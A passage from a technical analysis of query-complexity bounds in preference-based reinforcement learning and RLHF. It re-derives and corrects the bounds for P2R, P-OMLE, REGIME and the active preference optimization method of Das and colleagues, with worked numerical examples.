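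The interface inverts the link function before it compares candidates, so d describes rewards rather than preference probabilities. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove in *Eluder dimension* that the eluder dimension of linear models passed through a link function must grow with κ, so an analysis based on the dimension of the preference probabilities could contain κ twice, once explicitly and once inside d. For the logistic link, their lower bound is exponential in the size of the weights, but the constant in the exponent is only 1/4,300, so the bound is more informative about growth rates than about problems of ordinary size.

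### From d trajectories to d² comparisons

Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues states that P2R needs

Õ(d²/(α²g(ε)²))

comparisons, where α = 1/κ is the smallest slope of the link function and g(ε) is the largest label error with which the RL algorithm still finds an ε-optimal policy. The number of episodes in the environment is the same as with true rewards. If the RL algorithm fails with probability at most δ, the combination fails with probability at most 2δ.

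The proof sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2 and requires every human-based label to be accurate to within ε₀/(4√d). The squared errors of d such labels then add up to at most ε₀²/16, which is less than β, so step 4 never discards the true reward function.

Suppose a trajectory fails the test in step 2. Two candidates then disagree about it by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them differs from the true gap by at least ε₀. That candidate fits the earlier labels to within √β = ε₀/2 in total, and those labels are within ε₀/4 of the truth, so it is within ε₀ of the true reward function on the earlier trajectories. The new trajectory is therefore ε₀-independent of the earlier ones, which by the definition of the eluder dimension can happen at most d times. To avoid assuming this bound, the full proof first allows for up to 2d labels, and the inequality still holds. Trajectories that pass the test get a label within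 2ε₀ = g(ε) of the truth, because the true reward function is one of the candidates.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of repetitions, as it does for a single gap. For an accuracy of ε₀/(4√d), the interface needs

m ≈ d·log(d/δ)/(α²g(ε)²)

answers for each trajectory. One factor of d in the theorem thus counts trajectories. The other comes from the accuracy of the labels, whose errors accumulate over d measurements.

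With ten features, a largest gap of 4 and g(ε) = 0.1, the formula gives about 3.2 million repetitions of each comparison, ignoring constants and logarithms. Including those from the proof multiplies this figure by about 1,700 for δ = 0.05.

### How much label error the RL algorithm tolerates

Theorem 4 depends on the accuracy ε of the final policy only through g(ε), which varies with the RL algorithm. Wang and colleagues work out three cases.

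| RL algorithm | What the person compares | Tolerated label error g(ε), up to constants | Comparisons, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | two state–action pairs | ε/H | κ²H²d²/ε², with d = \|S\|\|A\| |
| GOLF | two state–action pairs | ε/(H√d_BE) | κ²H²d_BE·d²/ε² |
| OMLE | two trajectories | ε/√d_R | κ²d_R·d²/ε² |

UCBVI-BF learns in tabular environments, which have few enough states and actions to list. If every reward label is wrong by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy over H steps is wrong by at most ε/4. An algorithm that finds an ε/2-optimal policy for the wrong labels therefore has an ε-optimal policy for the true rewards. This argument works for every tabular algorithm, because such algorithms can run on any table of rewards, including a slightly wrong one. Proposition 5 combines it with Theorem 4 to give a bound of d² comparisons and Õ(H³|S||A|/ε²) episodes.

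GOLF, the algorithm in Proposition 6, learns a function that predicts the future reward of each action. Its sample complexity depends on the Bellman eluder dimension d_BE, which applies the eluder idea to the errors in these predictions. Wrong labels may no longer fit the assumed class of functions exactly, and the error GOLF can tolerate is smaller by a factor of √d_BE. Because the number of comparisons depends on the square of g(ε), it grows by an additional factor of d_BE. Jin and colleagues show that d_BE is about d for linear functions, so the total number of comparisons is of order d³.

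Jin and colleagues also note that GOLF's search for the most optimistic function has no efficient general solution, whereas the tabular combination is computationally efficient. Their sample-size guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from all episodes and holds with probability at least 1/2. To reduce the failure probability to δ, a developer can run GOLF several times and keep the policy with the best measured value, which increases the sample size by a factor of order log(1/δ).

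For comparisons of whole trajectories, Proposition 7 uses optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE). OMLE keeps every model of the environment that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one, and follows the policy that would get the most reward under the most favourable of these models. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, 2022) shows that OMLE learns in many kinds of environment, including some where the learner sees only part of the state.

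The version of OMLE in Proposition 7 also keeps every reward function that is within ε′ of all labels so far. After T rounds, such a function can be wrong by about ε′ on every one of T trajectories, so its squared errors can reach order Tε′². The standard eluder argument bounds the sum of errors on new trajectories by the square root of d_R times T times this amount, which is T·ε′·√d_R. The average error is thus ε′√d_R, and keeping it below ε requires ε′ of order ε/√d_R. For linear rewards, Theorem 4 then gives

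κ²d²/g(ε)² = κ²d²·(d/ε²) = κ²d³/ε².

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote this sample size for the method of Wang et al. It grows as d³ because the interface is paired with an RL algorithm that tolerates label errors only of order ε/√d. With a tabular algorithm, the number of comparisons grows only as d². Any RL algorithm for linear rewards that tolerated errors of order ε would also reduce the bound to κ²d²/ε².

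The factor κ also changes meaning between the rows of the table. A single step has a reward between 0 and 1, so two state–action pairs differ by at most 1, and in the Bradley–Terry model κ is about 5. Two trajectories of ten steps can differ by 10, which makes κ about 22,000. The propositions for single steps contain an explicit H². The one for trajectories does not, but its κ² grows like e^(2H). According to these bounds, asking about single steps therefore requires far fewer comparisons, provided that a person can judge one action without seeing what follows.

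Wang and colleagues offer a general conversion for algorithms without a robustness analysis. It replaces each label by a random number, either 2H or −2H, whose mean is the label, so a small error in the label changes the probabilities of the two outcomes only slightly. If an algorithm uses C episodes and each label is wrong by at most 1/C, the probability of any complete sequence of rewards changes by a factor of at most e, so the failure probability at most triples. This makes every algorithm 1/C-robust, but setting g(ε) = 1/C in Theorem 4 gives d²κ²C² comparisons. This bound grows with the number of episodes, so the method loses the advantage of a human workload that is independent of that number. When C is of order 1/ε², the bound is of order 1/ε⁴.

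### P-OMLE: comparisons inside the learning algorithm

Wang and colleagues attribute the high power of d to the separation between the interface and the RL algorithm. Their second method, P-OMLE, removes this separation. In each round it selects the combination of policy, reward function and transition model with the largest predicted advantage over τ₀, among all combinations that fit the data. The learner runs the policy once, a person compares the resulting trajectory with τ₀ once, and the algorithm updates its set of reward functions directly from the likelihood of the answers. It also runs a set of exploration policies, often just the selected policy, to improve its transition model.

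From Theorem 8 they derive a sample size of

Õ(H²d_P·|Π|²·log|P|/ε² + κ²H²d·log|R|/ε²).

Here |R| and |P| are the numbers of candidate reward functions and transition models, d_P is a version of the eluder dimension for transition models, and |Π| is the number of exploration policies per round. The second term contains only the first power of the eluder dimension, compared with the third power for P2R and OMLE. For linear rewards, however, the second term improves by only one factor of d. The class is infinite, so the number of functions needed to approximate it replaces |R|, and the logarithm of that number is itself about d. The second term is then κ²H²d²/ε². Its H² appears to come from the way the proof merges two error terms. The sampling noise of the trajectories contributes a factor of H and the errors in the reward function contribute κ, but the theorem multiplies the two.

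The first term is the drawback of the change, because P-OMLE requests a comparison in every round and people have to keep answering while the algorithm learns how the environment works. Suppose the environment's state has five variables with four values each, the agent has four actions, and the next value of each variable depends on two variables. With ten bits of precision per parameter, the quantities Wang and colleagues give for such factored environments make the first term about 4 × 10^10/ε², leaving out powers of H. If the reward is a sum of one contribution per variable, it has 20 features, and P2R with OMLE needs about 8,000κ²/ε² comparisons. P-OMLE's second term is about 4,000κ²/ε², so P-OMLE needs fewer comparisons overall only if κ exceeds about 3,200, which corresponds to reward gaps of slightly more than 8.

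Theorem 8 bounds the regret Σ_t [V(π\*) − V(π_t)], which counts one policy per round and leaves out the reference trajectory. It therefore bounds only the expected suboptimality of a policy drawn at random from the T rounds. P2R inherits the guarantee of the RL algorithm it uses, so with a suitable algorithm it can produce a single policy that is ε-optimal with high probability.

### Rankings of K trajectories and repeated answers

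Theorem 10 extends P2R to people who rank K trajectories at once. It assumes the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best trajectory with probability proportional to e^(reward), then picks the second best from the remainder in the same way, and so on. In this model the outcomes for disjoint pairs within one ranking are statistically independent. A list made up of K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ therefore yields K/2 independent comparisons, and the number of queries becomes

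Õ(κ²d²/(g(ε)²·min{K, m})).

For K ≥ 2m a single ranking per trajectory is enough, which leaves only about d rankings in total.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this saving may be an artefact of the model, because one person is unlikely to rank many copies of the same two items independently. Theorem 4 depends on a similar assumption, since P2R requires m independent answers to one question, and m can run into the millions. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, and further answers then carry no information about the size of the gap. Asking many people restores independence, but the randomness then reflects differences between them, and the known link function has to describe the whole group. P-OMLE is less affected by this problem because it compares a newly generated trajectory with τ₀ in each round.

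### Does the method need κ²?

The proof of Theorem 4 uses Hoeffding's inequality only to determine m, so Bernstein's inequality can replace it without any other change to the interface.

Let x be the true gap between τ and τ₀, let s = σ′(x), and suppose that the label should be accurate to within u ≤ 1 with probability at least 1 − δ′. Write L = log(2/δ′). For the logistic link the variance of an answer is s, and Bernstein's inequality gives

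|p̂ − σ(x)| ≤ √(2sL/m) + 2L/(3m).

Because the logistic function σ is self-concordant, its slope at a distance v from x is at least s·e^(−v), where s is the slope at x. Moving a distance u away from x therefore changes σ by at least s(1 − e^(−u)), which is at least 0.63su when u ≤ 1. If the error in p̂ is smaller than this, the label must be within u of x.

With m = 8κL/u² repetitions, the first term of the error is (u/2)·√(s/κ), which is at most 0.5su because s ≥ 1/κ. The second term is u²/(12κ), which is at most 0.09su. Their sum is below 0.63su, so this many repetitions is enough.

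Theorem 4 needs u = g(ε)/(8√d), which gives m = 512κdL/g(ε)². The constants in the original proof give 256κ²dL/g(ε)², larger by a factor of κ/2, or about 1,500 for a largest gap of 8. The rest of the proof uses only the accuracy of the labels and remains valid. For the logistic link, P2R therefore needs

Õ(κd²/g(ε)²)

comparisons. Other links within the assumptions of Wang and colleagues can still require κ², as the nearly random person with σ(x) = 1/2 + x/κ shows.

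With OMLE and linear rewards, the corrected count is κd³/ε², which has the same powers of κ, d and ε as the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. For the Bradley–Terry model, the lower power of κ that they present as an improvement over Wang et al. comes from the choice of concentration inequality. A similar correction is possible for P-OMLE, whose proof bounds the squared errors in the preference probabilities and divides them by α². For linear rewards and the logistic link, the ellipsoid around the likelihood-ratio set can replace this step, which changes κ² to κ in the reward part of the bound.

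The formula for m contains κ instead of 1/σ′(x) only because x is not available to the interface beforehand. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace α, which might remove the exponential dependence on H. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) claims the first algorithm without an exponential dependence on the reward scale. In P2R, the local slope depends on τ₀, which comes from a random policy, so the reward gap between τ₀ and a good trajectory may be close to the largest possible.

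## Choosing trajectory pairs before asking anyone: the optimal design of Zhan et al.

P2R determines which trajectories need human comparisons while the RL algorithm is running, so people have to answer in several batches. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, REGIME, first explores the environment without any feedback, then selects the comparisons that would reveal most about an unknown linear reward and collects them all at once. The selection uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements to minimize the remaining uncertainty.

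### Optimal design in two dimensions

Suppose that a learner has three policies with expected features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Up to sign, the feature difference between two of them is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). A design gives each difference z a share w(z) of the comparisons, and its information matrix is

M(w) = Σ_z w(z) z zᵀ.

After n comparisons the design matrix V is about nM(w), so the squared uncertainty ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹} is about ‖z‖²_{M⁻¹}/n.

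A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M(w), which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of ‖z‖²_{M⁻¹} over all available differences, which is useful when the two policies to be compared are not yet known. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs are optimal under both criteria, and that a design is optimal exactly when this largest value equals d. With n comparisons, an optimal design therefore leaves a squared uncertainty of at most about d/n in every available direction.

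In the example, a learner that divides its comparisons equally between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets a determinant of 1/4 and a value of 4 for the untested difference (1, −1). Giving each of the three differences a third of the comparisons raises the determinant to 1/3, and all three values become 2, which is d. Adding a fourth policy with features (½, ½) would not change this design, because its differences from the other policies have values of 1.5 and 0.5, so the largest value is still 2.

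A learner can also build a design greedily, by adding at each step the difference z with the largest uncertainty ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}. This choice increases the determinant of V by the largest factor, 1 + ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹}. In the example with λ = 1, the greedy rule starts with (1, −1), the longest difference, and then uses all three differences about equally often.

### The steps of REGIME

REGIME applies the greedy rule to pairs of policies:

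1. The learner explores the environment and estimates its transition probabilities. For every policy, the estimates must be within ε′ of the truth on average over the states and actions that the policy visits.
2. With this model it can predict the expected features φ̂(π) of any policy. Starting from W = λI, it finds the two policies with the largest ‖φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′)‖_{W⁻¹}, adds the outer product of their difference to W, and repeats this N times.
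3. It runs each chosen pair of policies once in the real environment, which produces N pairs of trajectories.
4. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
5. The learner fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
6. It outputs the policy with the largest predicted value ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩.

Nothing before step 4 depends on anyone's answers, so many people can label the pairs in parallel. A developer can also reuse the trajectories for a second group with different preferences, as long as the same features describe that group's rewards. Because the learner fixes all pairs in advance, the estimation theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies directly. REGIME also depends less than P2R on repeated answers to one question, since running the same two policies again usually produces new trajectories.

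The disadvantage is that the design cannot account for the link function's curvature. Suppose that θ\* = (8, 0) in the example above. A comparison with difference (1, 0) has a gap of 8, so its Fisher information about the first weight is 1/2,983. Comparing the fourth policy with the first gives the shorter difference (½, ½) and a gap of 4. If the second weight is already known, this comparison's information about the first weight is (1/4)/57, or about 1/226, which is 13 times as much. The optimal design never uses this comparison, because M(w) depends only on the length and direction of each difference. A design based on Fisher information would require at least a rough estimate of θ\* before anyone had answered a question.

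### The factors in Theorem 1

REGIME has to estimate Hd weights, d for each of the H steps. At every step the weights have length at most B and the features length at most R. Theorem 1 states that REGIME outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ if

λ ≥ 4HR²,

N ≥ Õ(λκ²B²R²H⁴d² log(1/δ)/ε²),

ε′ ≤ ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)).

The policy class can be arbitrarily large, because its size does not appear in the theorem.

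If the model is exact, the proof starts from

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ ‖φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)‖_{W⁻¹} · ‖θ\* − θ̂‖_W.

The first factor measures how well the comparisons cover the direction between the best policy and the output. In every round the greedy rule chose a pair at least as uncertain as this one, and uncertainty only falls as W grows. The final uncertainty about φ(π\*) − φ(π̂) is therefore at most the average uncertainty of the chosen pairs. By the elliptical potential bound in Hd dimensions, that average is at most

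√(2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd))/N).

This step solves a problem with the potential bound, which limits uncertainty only in the directions the learner has compared. The condition λ ≥ 4HR² keeps each uncertainty below 1, because the features of two trajectories differ by at most 2R√H.

The second factor is the estimation error. Up to constants and logarithms, its square is at most

κ²Hd + λHB² + H³dB²R².

The first two terms come from the estimation theorem of Zhu and colleagues, applied to Hd weights. That theorem uses the matrix V of the observed trajectories to measure the error, whereas W contains the expected features of policies. The third term accounts for the difference between V and W.

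Zhan and colleagues then replace this sum with λκ²B²R²H³d. Multiplying by Hd from the first factor and dividing by ε² gives the number of comparisons in Theorem 1. The replacement is valid when quantities such as B and R are at least 1, but it multiplies terms that only need to be added, and the result depends on the units of the features. Making all features ten times larger and all weights ten times smaller leaves every reward unchanged but multiplies the smallest permitted λ, and therefore the bound, by 100.

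Keeping the sum and setting λ = 4HR² gives

N = Õ((κ²H²d² + B²R²H⁴d²)/ε²).

The factors B, R and H⁴ now multiply only the term without κ. This bound does not change with the units.

### Does the newer radius replace κ² by κ?

κ enters the proof only through the estimation theorem, so the ellipsoid around the likelihood-ratio set can take that theorem's place. The squared error in the norm of V is then of order κHd + λHB² instead of κ²Hd + λHB². The conversion from V to W stays the same because its extra term does not contain κ.

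The likelihood-ratio argument was stated for a ball of weight vectors, but REGIME must also exclude weights that predict gaps above r_max. The remaining set is still convex, so shrinking it towards θ̂ gives a subset of it, and the volume calculation works as before. The slope of the link function is also at least 1/κ everywhere on the line between θ̂ and θ\*, as the ellipsoid requires.

For the Bradley–Terry model, REGIME therefore needs only

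N = Õ((κH²d² + B²R²H⁴d²)/ε²)

comparisons, with no change to the way it selects them. Its dependence on κ and d is the κd²/ε² derived earlier for the average error in the compared gaps, and it now holds for the final policy.

The table shows both corrections, without constants and logarithms, for ten steps, ten features per step, B = R = 1, a largest gap of 8 and ε = 0.1.

| Version of the bound | Comparisons |
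|---|---|
| Theorem 1 as stated, with λ = 4HR² | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| Terms added instead of multiplied | 8.9 × 10^12 |
| Terms added, newer confidence radius | 3.1 × 10^9 |

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe their bound of κd³/ε² as an improvement in κ over that of Zhan and colleagues. As with P2R, the improvement comes from how the analysis treats noise. If REGIME is analyzed with the same confidence radius, the number of human comparisons it needs scales with the same power of κ and one fewer factor of d.

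### Human comparisons and trajectories

The learner needs N pairs of trajectories for people to compare and additional trajectories to learn the transition model. Errors in this model make the predicted features wrong and accumulate from step to step, so they can change the predicted value of a policy by about BRH²ε′. Over N rounds this adds about √N·BRH²ε′ to the estimation error in the norm of W. Multiplying by the coverage factor √(Hd/N) cancels N and leaves BR√(H⁵d)·ε′. The third condition of Theorem 1 requires this term to stay below ε.

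In a tabular environment, learning a model to accuracy ε′ takes on the order of |S|²|A|/ε′² trajectories, ignoring powers of H. Since ε′ must be of order ε/√d, this becomes |S|²|A|d/ε². This extra term adds to the paper's count of trajectory pairs but not to its count of human comparisons, which is κ²d²/ε².

The number of human comparisons does not depend on the number of states only if a few features describe the reward. A developer who knows nothing about the reward of a tabular environment can give every state–action pair its own feature, which makes d = |S||A|. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, κ²d² is 10^8 κ², so people have to answer far more questions than in a problem with ten features.

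### Linear Markov decision processes

Tabular bounds are useless when there are too many states to list. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are linear in known features: P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ for an unknown function μ. Learning these probabilities accurately for every next state could still require more trajectories as |S| grows.

REGIME uses the model only to predict φ(π), which consists of Hd numbers for each policy. Zhan and colleagues point out that each number is the value of π under a particular reward. For example, if the reward is the third feature at step 5 and zero at all other steps, the value of π is the third entry of its expected features at step 5. The learner can therefore estimate φ(π) with ordinary policy evaluation methods, without a full transition model.

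Their algorithm for this case, REGIME-lin, first collects K exploratory trajectories, using a reward that is high wherever its predictions are still uncertain. It then estimates every entry of φ(π) by least squares and selects comparisons as before. Theorem 2 requires

K ≥ Õ(H⁹B²R⁴d⁵ log(𝒩/δ)/ε²),

where 𝒩 is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to a given accuracy. The number of human comparisons is the same as in Theorem 1.

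Unlike Theorem 1, this result depends on the size of the policy class. Zhan and colleagues propose softmax policies, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear score. If the weights in the score can be large enough, the best softmax policy is within ε of the best policy overall. For this class, log 𝒩 is at most Hd times a logarithm, so K grows as d⁶. The error the theorem allows shrinks exponentially with H, so the logarithm contributes another factor of H, and K grows roughly as H¹¹.

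With ten features, and leaving out factors of H, B and R, exploration takes d⁶/ε² = 10⁶/ε² trajectories and no human involvement, while the comparisons take κ²d²/ε² = 100κ²/ε² trajectories. Exploration therefore accounts for most of the trajectories unless κ exceeds 100, which corresponds to a largest gap of about 4.6.

### Comparing two actions in one state

When every step can bring a reward, r_max grows in proportion to the length of a trajectory and κ grows exponentially. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by changing the question. They show a person a state s at step h and two possible actions, and assume that

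P(the person prefers a to a′) = σ(A\*_h(s, a) − A\*_h(s, a′)).

The advantage A\*_h(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from now on. It is zero for a best action and negative for all others. If no action has an advantage below −B_adv, two advantages in the same state differ by at most B_adv. The curvature factor is then κ_adv = 2 + e^(B_adv) + e^(−B_adv). The paper's appendix mistakenly doubles the exponents, as in its formula for κ.

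B_adv is small if the agent can recover from mistakes. In a driving task with 100 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 100, which makes κ about 3 × 10^43. If a wrong action never reduces the total reward by more than 2, because the car can return to its lane, κ_adv is 9.5. The method gains nothing if one wrong action can ruin the whole trajectory, because B_adv is then as large as r_max.

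The algorithm, REGIME-action, treats each step h separately. It looks for two policies whose actions have the most different features in the states that the first policy reaches, runs the first policy up to step h, and asks a person to choose between one action from each. The features predict advantages, so the learner estimates a linear advantage function for every step and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. Theorem 3 guarantees an ε-optimal policy for λ ≥ 4R² and

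N ≥ Õ(λκ_adv²B²R²H²d² log(1/δ)/ε²).

N is the number of comparisons for each step, so people answer HN questions in total. The factor H² arises because the errors of all H steps add up, so each step may contribute only ε/H. The theorem assumes that the transitions are known. If they are unknown, the learner again needs a reward-free exploration phase. The newer confidence radius also applies here and replaces κ_adv² with κ_adv.

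Theorem 3 assumes much more about the people who answer. Wang and colleagues also use comparisons of single state–action pairs, but they ask a person to judge only the immediate reward. Theorem 3 requires the person to know how each action will turn out if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In chess, they would have to judge a move by the result of best play, including lines they could not find themselves. A weaker player may prefer a safe move to a stronger one that requires precise follow-up, and the learner would then estimate advantages based on how that player would continue. REGIME-action does not need a final planning step because the answers already reflect the results of planning.

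The proof needs linearity only for the difference in advantage between two actions that a person compares in the same state. This difference is linear in the features in a linear Markov decision process. The advantage itself may not be, because it subtracts a value that can depend arbitrarily on the state, but this value cancels in the difference.

### Why the search over policy pairs is hard

Step 2 of REGIME has to find the two policies with the largest ‖φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′)‖_{W⁻¹}. A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. The expected features are linear in this measure, and in a tabular environment the possible measures form a polytope. Finding the best policy for a given reward means maximizing a linear function over the polytope, which linear programming does efficiently.

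The uncertainty, however, is a norm and therefore convex. A convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, but a corner can have a higher value than all its neighbours and still be far below the maximum. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, and there are |A|^|S| of these even counting only those that ignore the step number. With 10 actions and 1,000 states, that is 10^1000.

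Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call the problem intractable even for tabular environments with known transitions. They attribute this result to *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), which studies learners that see only the total reward of each trajectory. They add that convex maximization is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. A small construction shows that the problems arising from policies are no easier, which general NP-hardness alone does not establish.

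The construction uses Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible connect different groups. The environment has one step for each node, where the agent's action assigns the node to group +1 or group −1 and has no effect on later states. Each link has one feature. The action for the node at one end of the link adds that node's group number to the feature, and the action for the node at the other end subtracts its group number. After the last step, the feature is 2 or −2 if the link connects different groups and 0 otherwise, so the squared length of the feature vector is four times the number of links between the groups. In the first round, when the design matrix is still λI, the most different pair of policies consists of a best division and the same division with the groups swapped, so finding this pair solves Max-Cut.

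This argument sums the features over all steps, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do. Zhan and colleagues use separate features for each step. With those features, the steps of this environment contribute independently in the first round, but W⁻¹ links them once W contains a comparison.

A developer can avoid the search by restricting REGIME to a list of candidate policies. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 pairs to check. Theorem 1 still holds, but it then guarantees only a policy close to the best one on the list.

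The learner can also search approximately for the most uncertain pair. If it always finds a pair with at least a fraction 1/c of the largest uncertainty, the coverage factor in the proof grows by a factor of at most c and the number of comparisons by at most c². To find such a pair, the learner can express feature differences in Hd coordinates for which W is the identity matrix. For each coordinate, ordinary planning finds the policies with the highest and lowest expected values. A vector's largest coordinate in absolute value is at least 1/√(Hd) of its length, so the best of these Hd pairs satisfies the condition with c = √(Hd).

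This version of REGIME solves 2Hd ordinary planning problems per round and needs Hd times as many comparisons. With the newer confidence radius, the number of comparisons scales with κ, d and ε as κd³/ε², the same as for the randomized exploration of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. It still requires a model that is accurate for all policies, a stronger requirement than the RL oracle their method uses.

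## Choosing prompts and answers actively: the contextual-bandit method of Das et al.

REGIME's search over pairs of policies is intractable in general, but in a contextual bandit the learner can list every possible comparison. For example, 10,000 prompts with four candidate answers each give only 60,000 pairs to check. Das et al.'s algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), searches such a list before every question.

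In this one-step problem, an answer a to a prompt x has reward ⟨θ\*, φ(x, a)⟩ and does not affect later prompts. The features φ(x, a) can come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, in which case θ\* holds the weights of a new last layer. The learner needs data only about the reward because it has no transition probabilities to learn.

During training the learner decides which prompts to ask about, but after deployment the users decide. Das and colleagues therefore judge a policy by its worst prompt:

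SubOpt(π̂) = max_x max_a [r(x, a) − r(x, π̂(x))].

If this value is small, users get near-optimal answers whatever mix of prompts they send, as long as the prompts and answers come from the pool that the learner searched.

### How APO chooses its questions

In each round APO goes through these steps:

1. For every prompt and every pair of answers, it computes the uncertainty ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖_{H⁻¹}, where H is the Hessian at the current estimate θ̂_t.
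2. It asks a person once about the pair with the largest uncertainty.
3. It recomputes the maximum likelihood estimate from all answers so far, subject to ‖θ‖ ≤ B, and updates H. (Das and colleagues write S for this bound B.)

After T rounds it averages the estimates, and its policy chooses the answer with the highest predicted reward for each prompt.

H weights past comparisons by the slope of the link function, so APO gives little weight to lopsided comparisons, which reveal little. But its rule for choosing the next comparison doesn't account for how much the answer is likely to reveal. In the earlier example with θ\* = (8, 0), once the learner knows the second weight well, APO chooses the difference (1, 0) over the more informative (½, ½), because (½, ½) has only half the uncertainty. A rule that multiplied the squared uncertainty by the estimated slope would choose (½, ½).

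### Theorem 4.3 in four steps

The proof bounds the loss for an arbitrary prompt x. Let z be the feature difference between the best answer to x and the final policy's answer.

First, the policy is optimal for the averaged weights, so its loss on x is at most the average of ⟨θ\* − θ̂_t, z⟩ over all rounds.

Second, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each of these terms by ‖θ\* − θ̂_t‖_{H_t} · ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹}. The first factor is at most the confidence radius that Das et al. derive from self-concordance, which is of order B^(3/2)·√d.

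Third, APO could have chosen the best answer to x and the policy's answer as its pair in round t. It chose a pair with difference z_t instead, so ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹} ≤ ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}. The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including the worst one.

Fourth, H_t ⪰ V_t/κ gives ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹} ≤ √κ · ‖z_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}, and by the elliptical potential bound the average of ‖z_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} is of order √(d/T).

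Multiplying the factors gives, up to constants and logarithms,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ B^(3/2) · √d · √κ · √(d/T) = B^(3/2) · d√(κ/T),

and therefore a sample size of

T = Õ(B³κd²/ε²).

The numbers of prompts and answers do not appear. Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ is unavoidable.

Summaries of this result often omit the factor B³, which can be large. With features of length at most 1, a largest gap of 8 corresponds to B = 4, so including B³ = 64 raises the earlier figure of 30 million comparisons to 1.9 billion.

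The factor B³ comes from measuring the error with H. Suppose that APO selects pairs by ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} instead, with λ = 4 so that no uncertainty exceeds 1. The ellipsoid around the likelihood-ratio set then provides a radius of order √(κd + B²), and the proof gives

T = Õ((κd² + B²d)/ε²).

This version does not need averaging either. Averaging the weights lets the proof compare z with z_t in the same round. This matters when uncertainty is measured with H_t, which changes with every new estimate, so the uncertainty about a pair can rise. With V, the uncertainty can only fall, so the last estimate satisfies the same bound.

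Because V depends only on the features of the chosen pairs, a learner that selects by V also does not need to wait for feedback and could choose all T questions in advance, as REGIME does. In a one-step problem with a known list of answers, the two methods use the same greedy rule and have the same κd²/ε² in their bounds.

Das and colleagues also extend APO to a general class of preference functions. Here they measure suboptimality as the probability that people prefer the best answer to the chosen one, minus ½. This version discards answers that others clearly beat. For linear rewards and the Bradley–Terry model, its bound is κd/√T, which corresponds to κ²d²/ε² comparisons for suboptimality ε. The extension also covers other link functions, such as the probit.

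### When uniform sampling fails

Developers usually pick prompts at random. Theorem 3.2 of Das and colleagues describes a problem in which this leads to a bad policy. The problem has N prompts with two answers each, and T is much smaller than N. The better answer's feature vector minus the worse answer's is (1, 0) for N − 1 "good" prompts and (−½, √3/2) for one "bad" prompt. With θ\* = α(½, √3/2), the reward gap is α/2 for every prompt.

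A learner that samples T prompts uniformly misses the bad one with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. For α = 2 log(N − 1), a person prefers the better answer with probability 1 − 1/N, so with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, all sampled prompts are good and every comparison favours the better answer. The maximum likelihood estimate within the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ α is then (α, 0). It predicts a gap of −α/2 for the bad prompt, so the policy chooses the wrong answer there.

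The theorem states that the resulting suboptimality is constant, but it equals α/2 = log(N − 1), which grows with the number of prompts N. The largest possible gap is α, so κ is about N². For N = 10,000 and T = 100, the learner fails with probability at least 98%, with a loss of 9.2 on the bad prompt, and κ is about 100 million. Averaged over all prompts, however, the loss is log(N − 1)/N, or about 0.0009.

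APO's own bound is also vacuous here. Even without the factor B^(3/2), d√(κ/T) is 2,000 for T = 100, while no policy's suboptimality can exceed 9.2. This quantity falls below 9.2 only after about 4.7 million comparisons, and by then uniform sampling has drawn the bad prompt hundreds of times. Theorems 3.2 and 4.3 therefore do not prove that APO beats uniform sampling on this problem.

A direct calculation shows how APO behaves on this problem. After one question about a good prompt, the bad prompt has the larger uncertainty, so APO selects it next. With probability (1 − 1/N)², both answers favour the better option, and by symmetry the maximum likelihood estimate is then exactly θ\*. A fixed plan that splits the questions evenly between the two feature differences would work just as well, because in this problem the learner needs to cover both directions but does not need to adapt to the answers.

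The failure does not depend on the extreme reward scale either. With α = 2, every true gap is 1 and κ is 9.5. If a uniform learner sees only good prompts, their answers determine the first weight but leave the second undetermined. Even slight regularisation then sets the second weight to zero, so the learner again predicts the wrong sign for the bad prompt and loses 1. This happens with probability close to 1 − T/N once T is large enough for most answers to favour the better option. APO's bound is now 2√(9.5/T), which falls below 1 after about 40 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the pool is large enough, APO therefore has a useful guarantee for a range of T in which uniform sampling fails.

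The failure still depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. With two answers per prompt, let M be the average of z_x z_xᵀ over all prompts, where z_x is the feature difference for prompt x. Uniform sampling gives V ≈ TM, so the average squared uncertainty over prompts is

tr(V⁻¹M) ≈ d/T.

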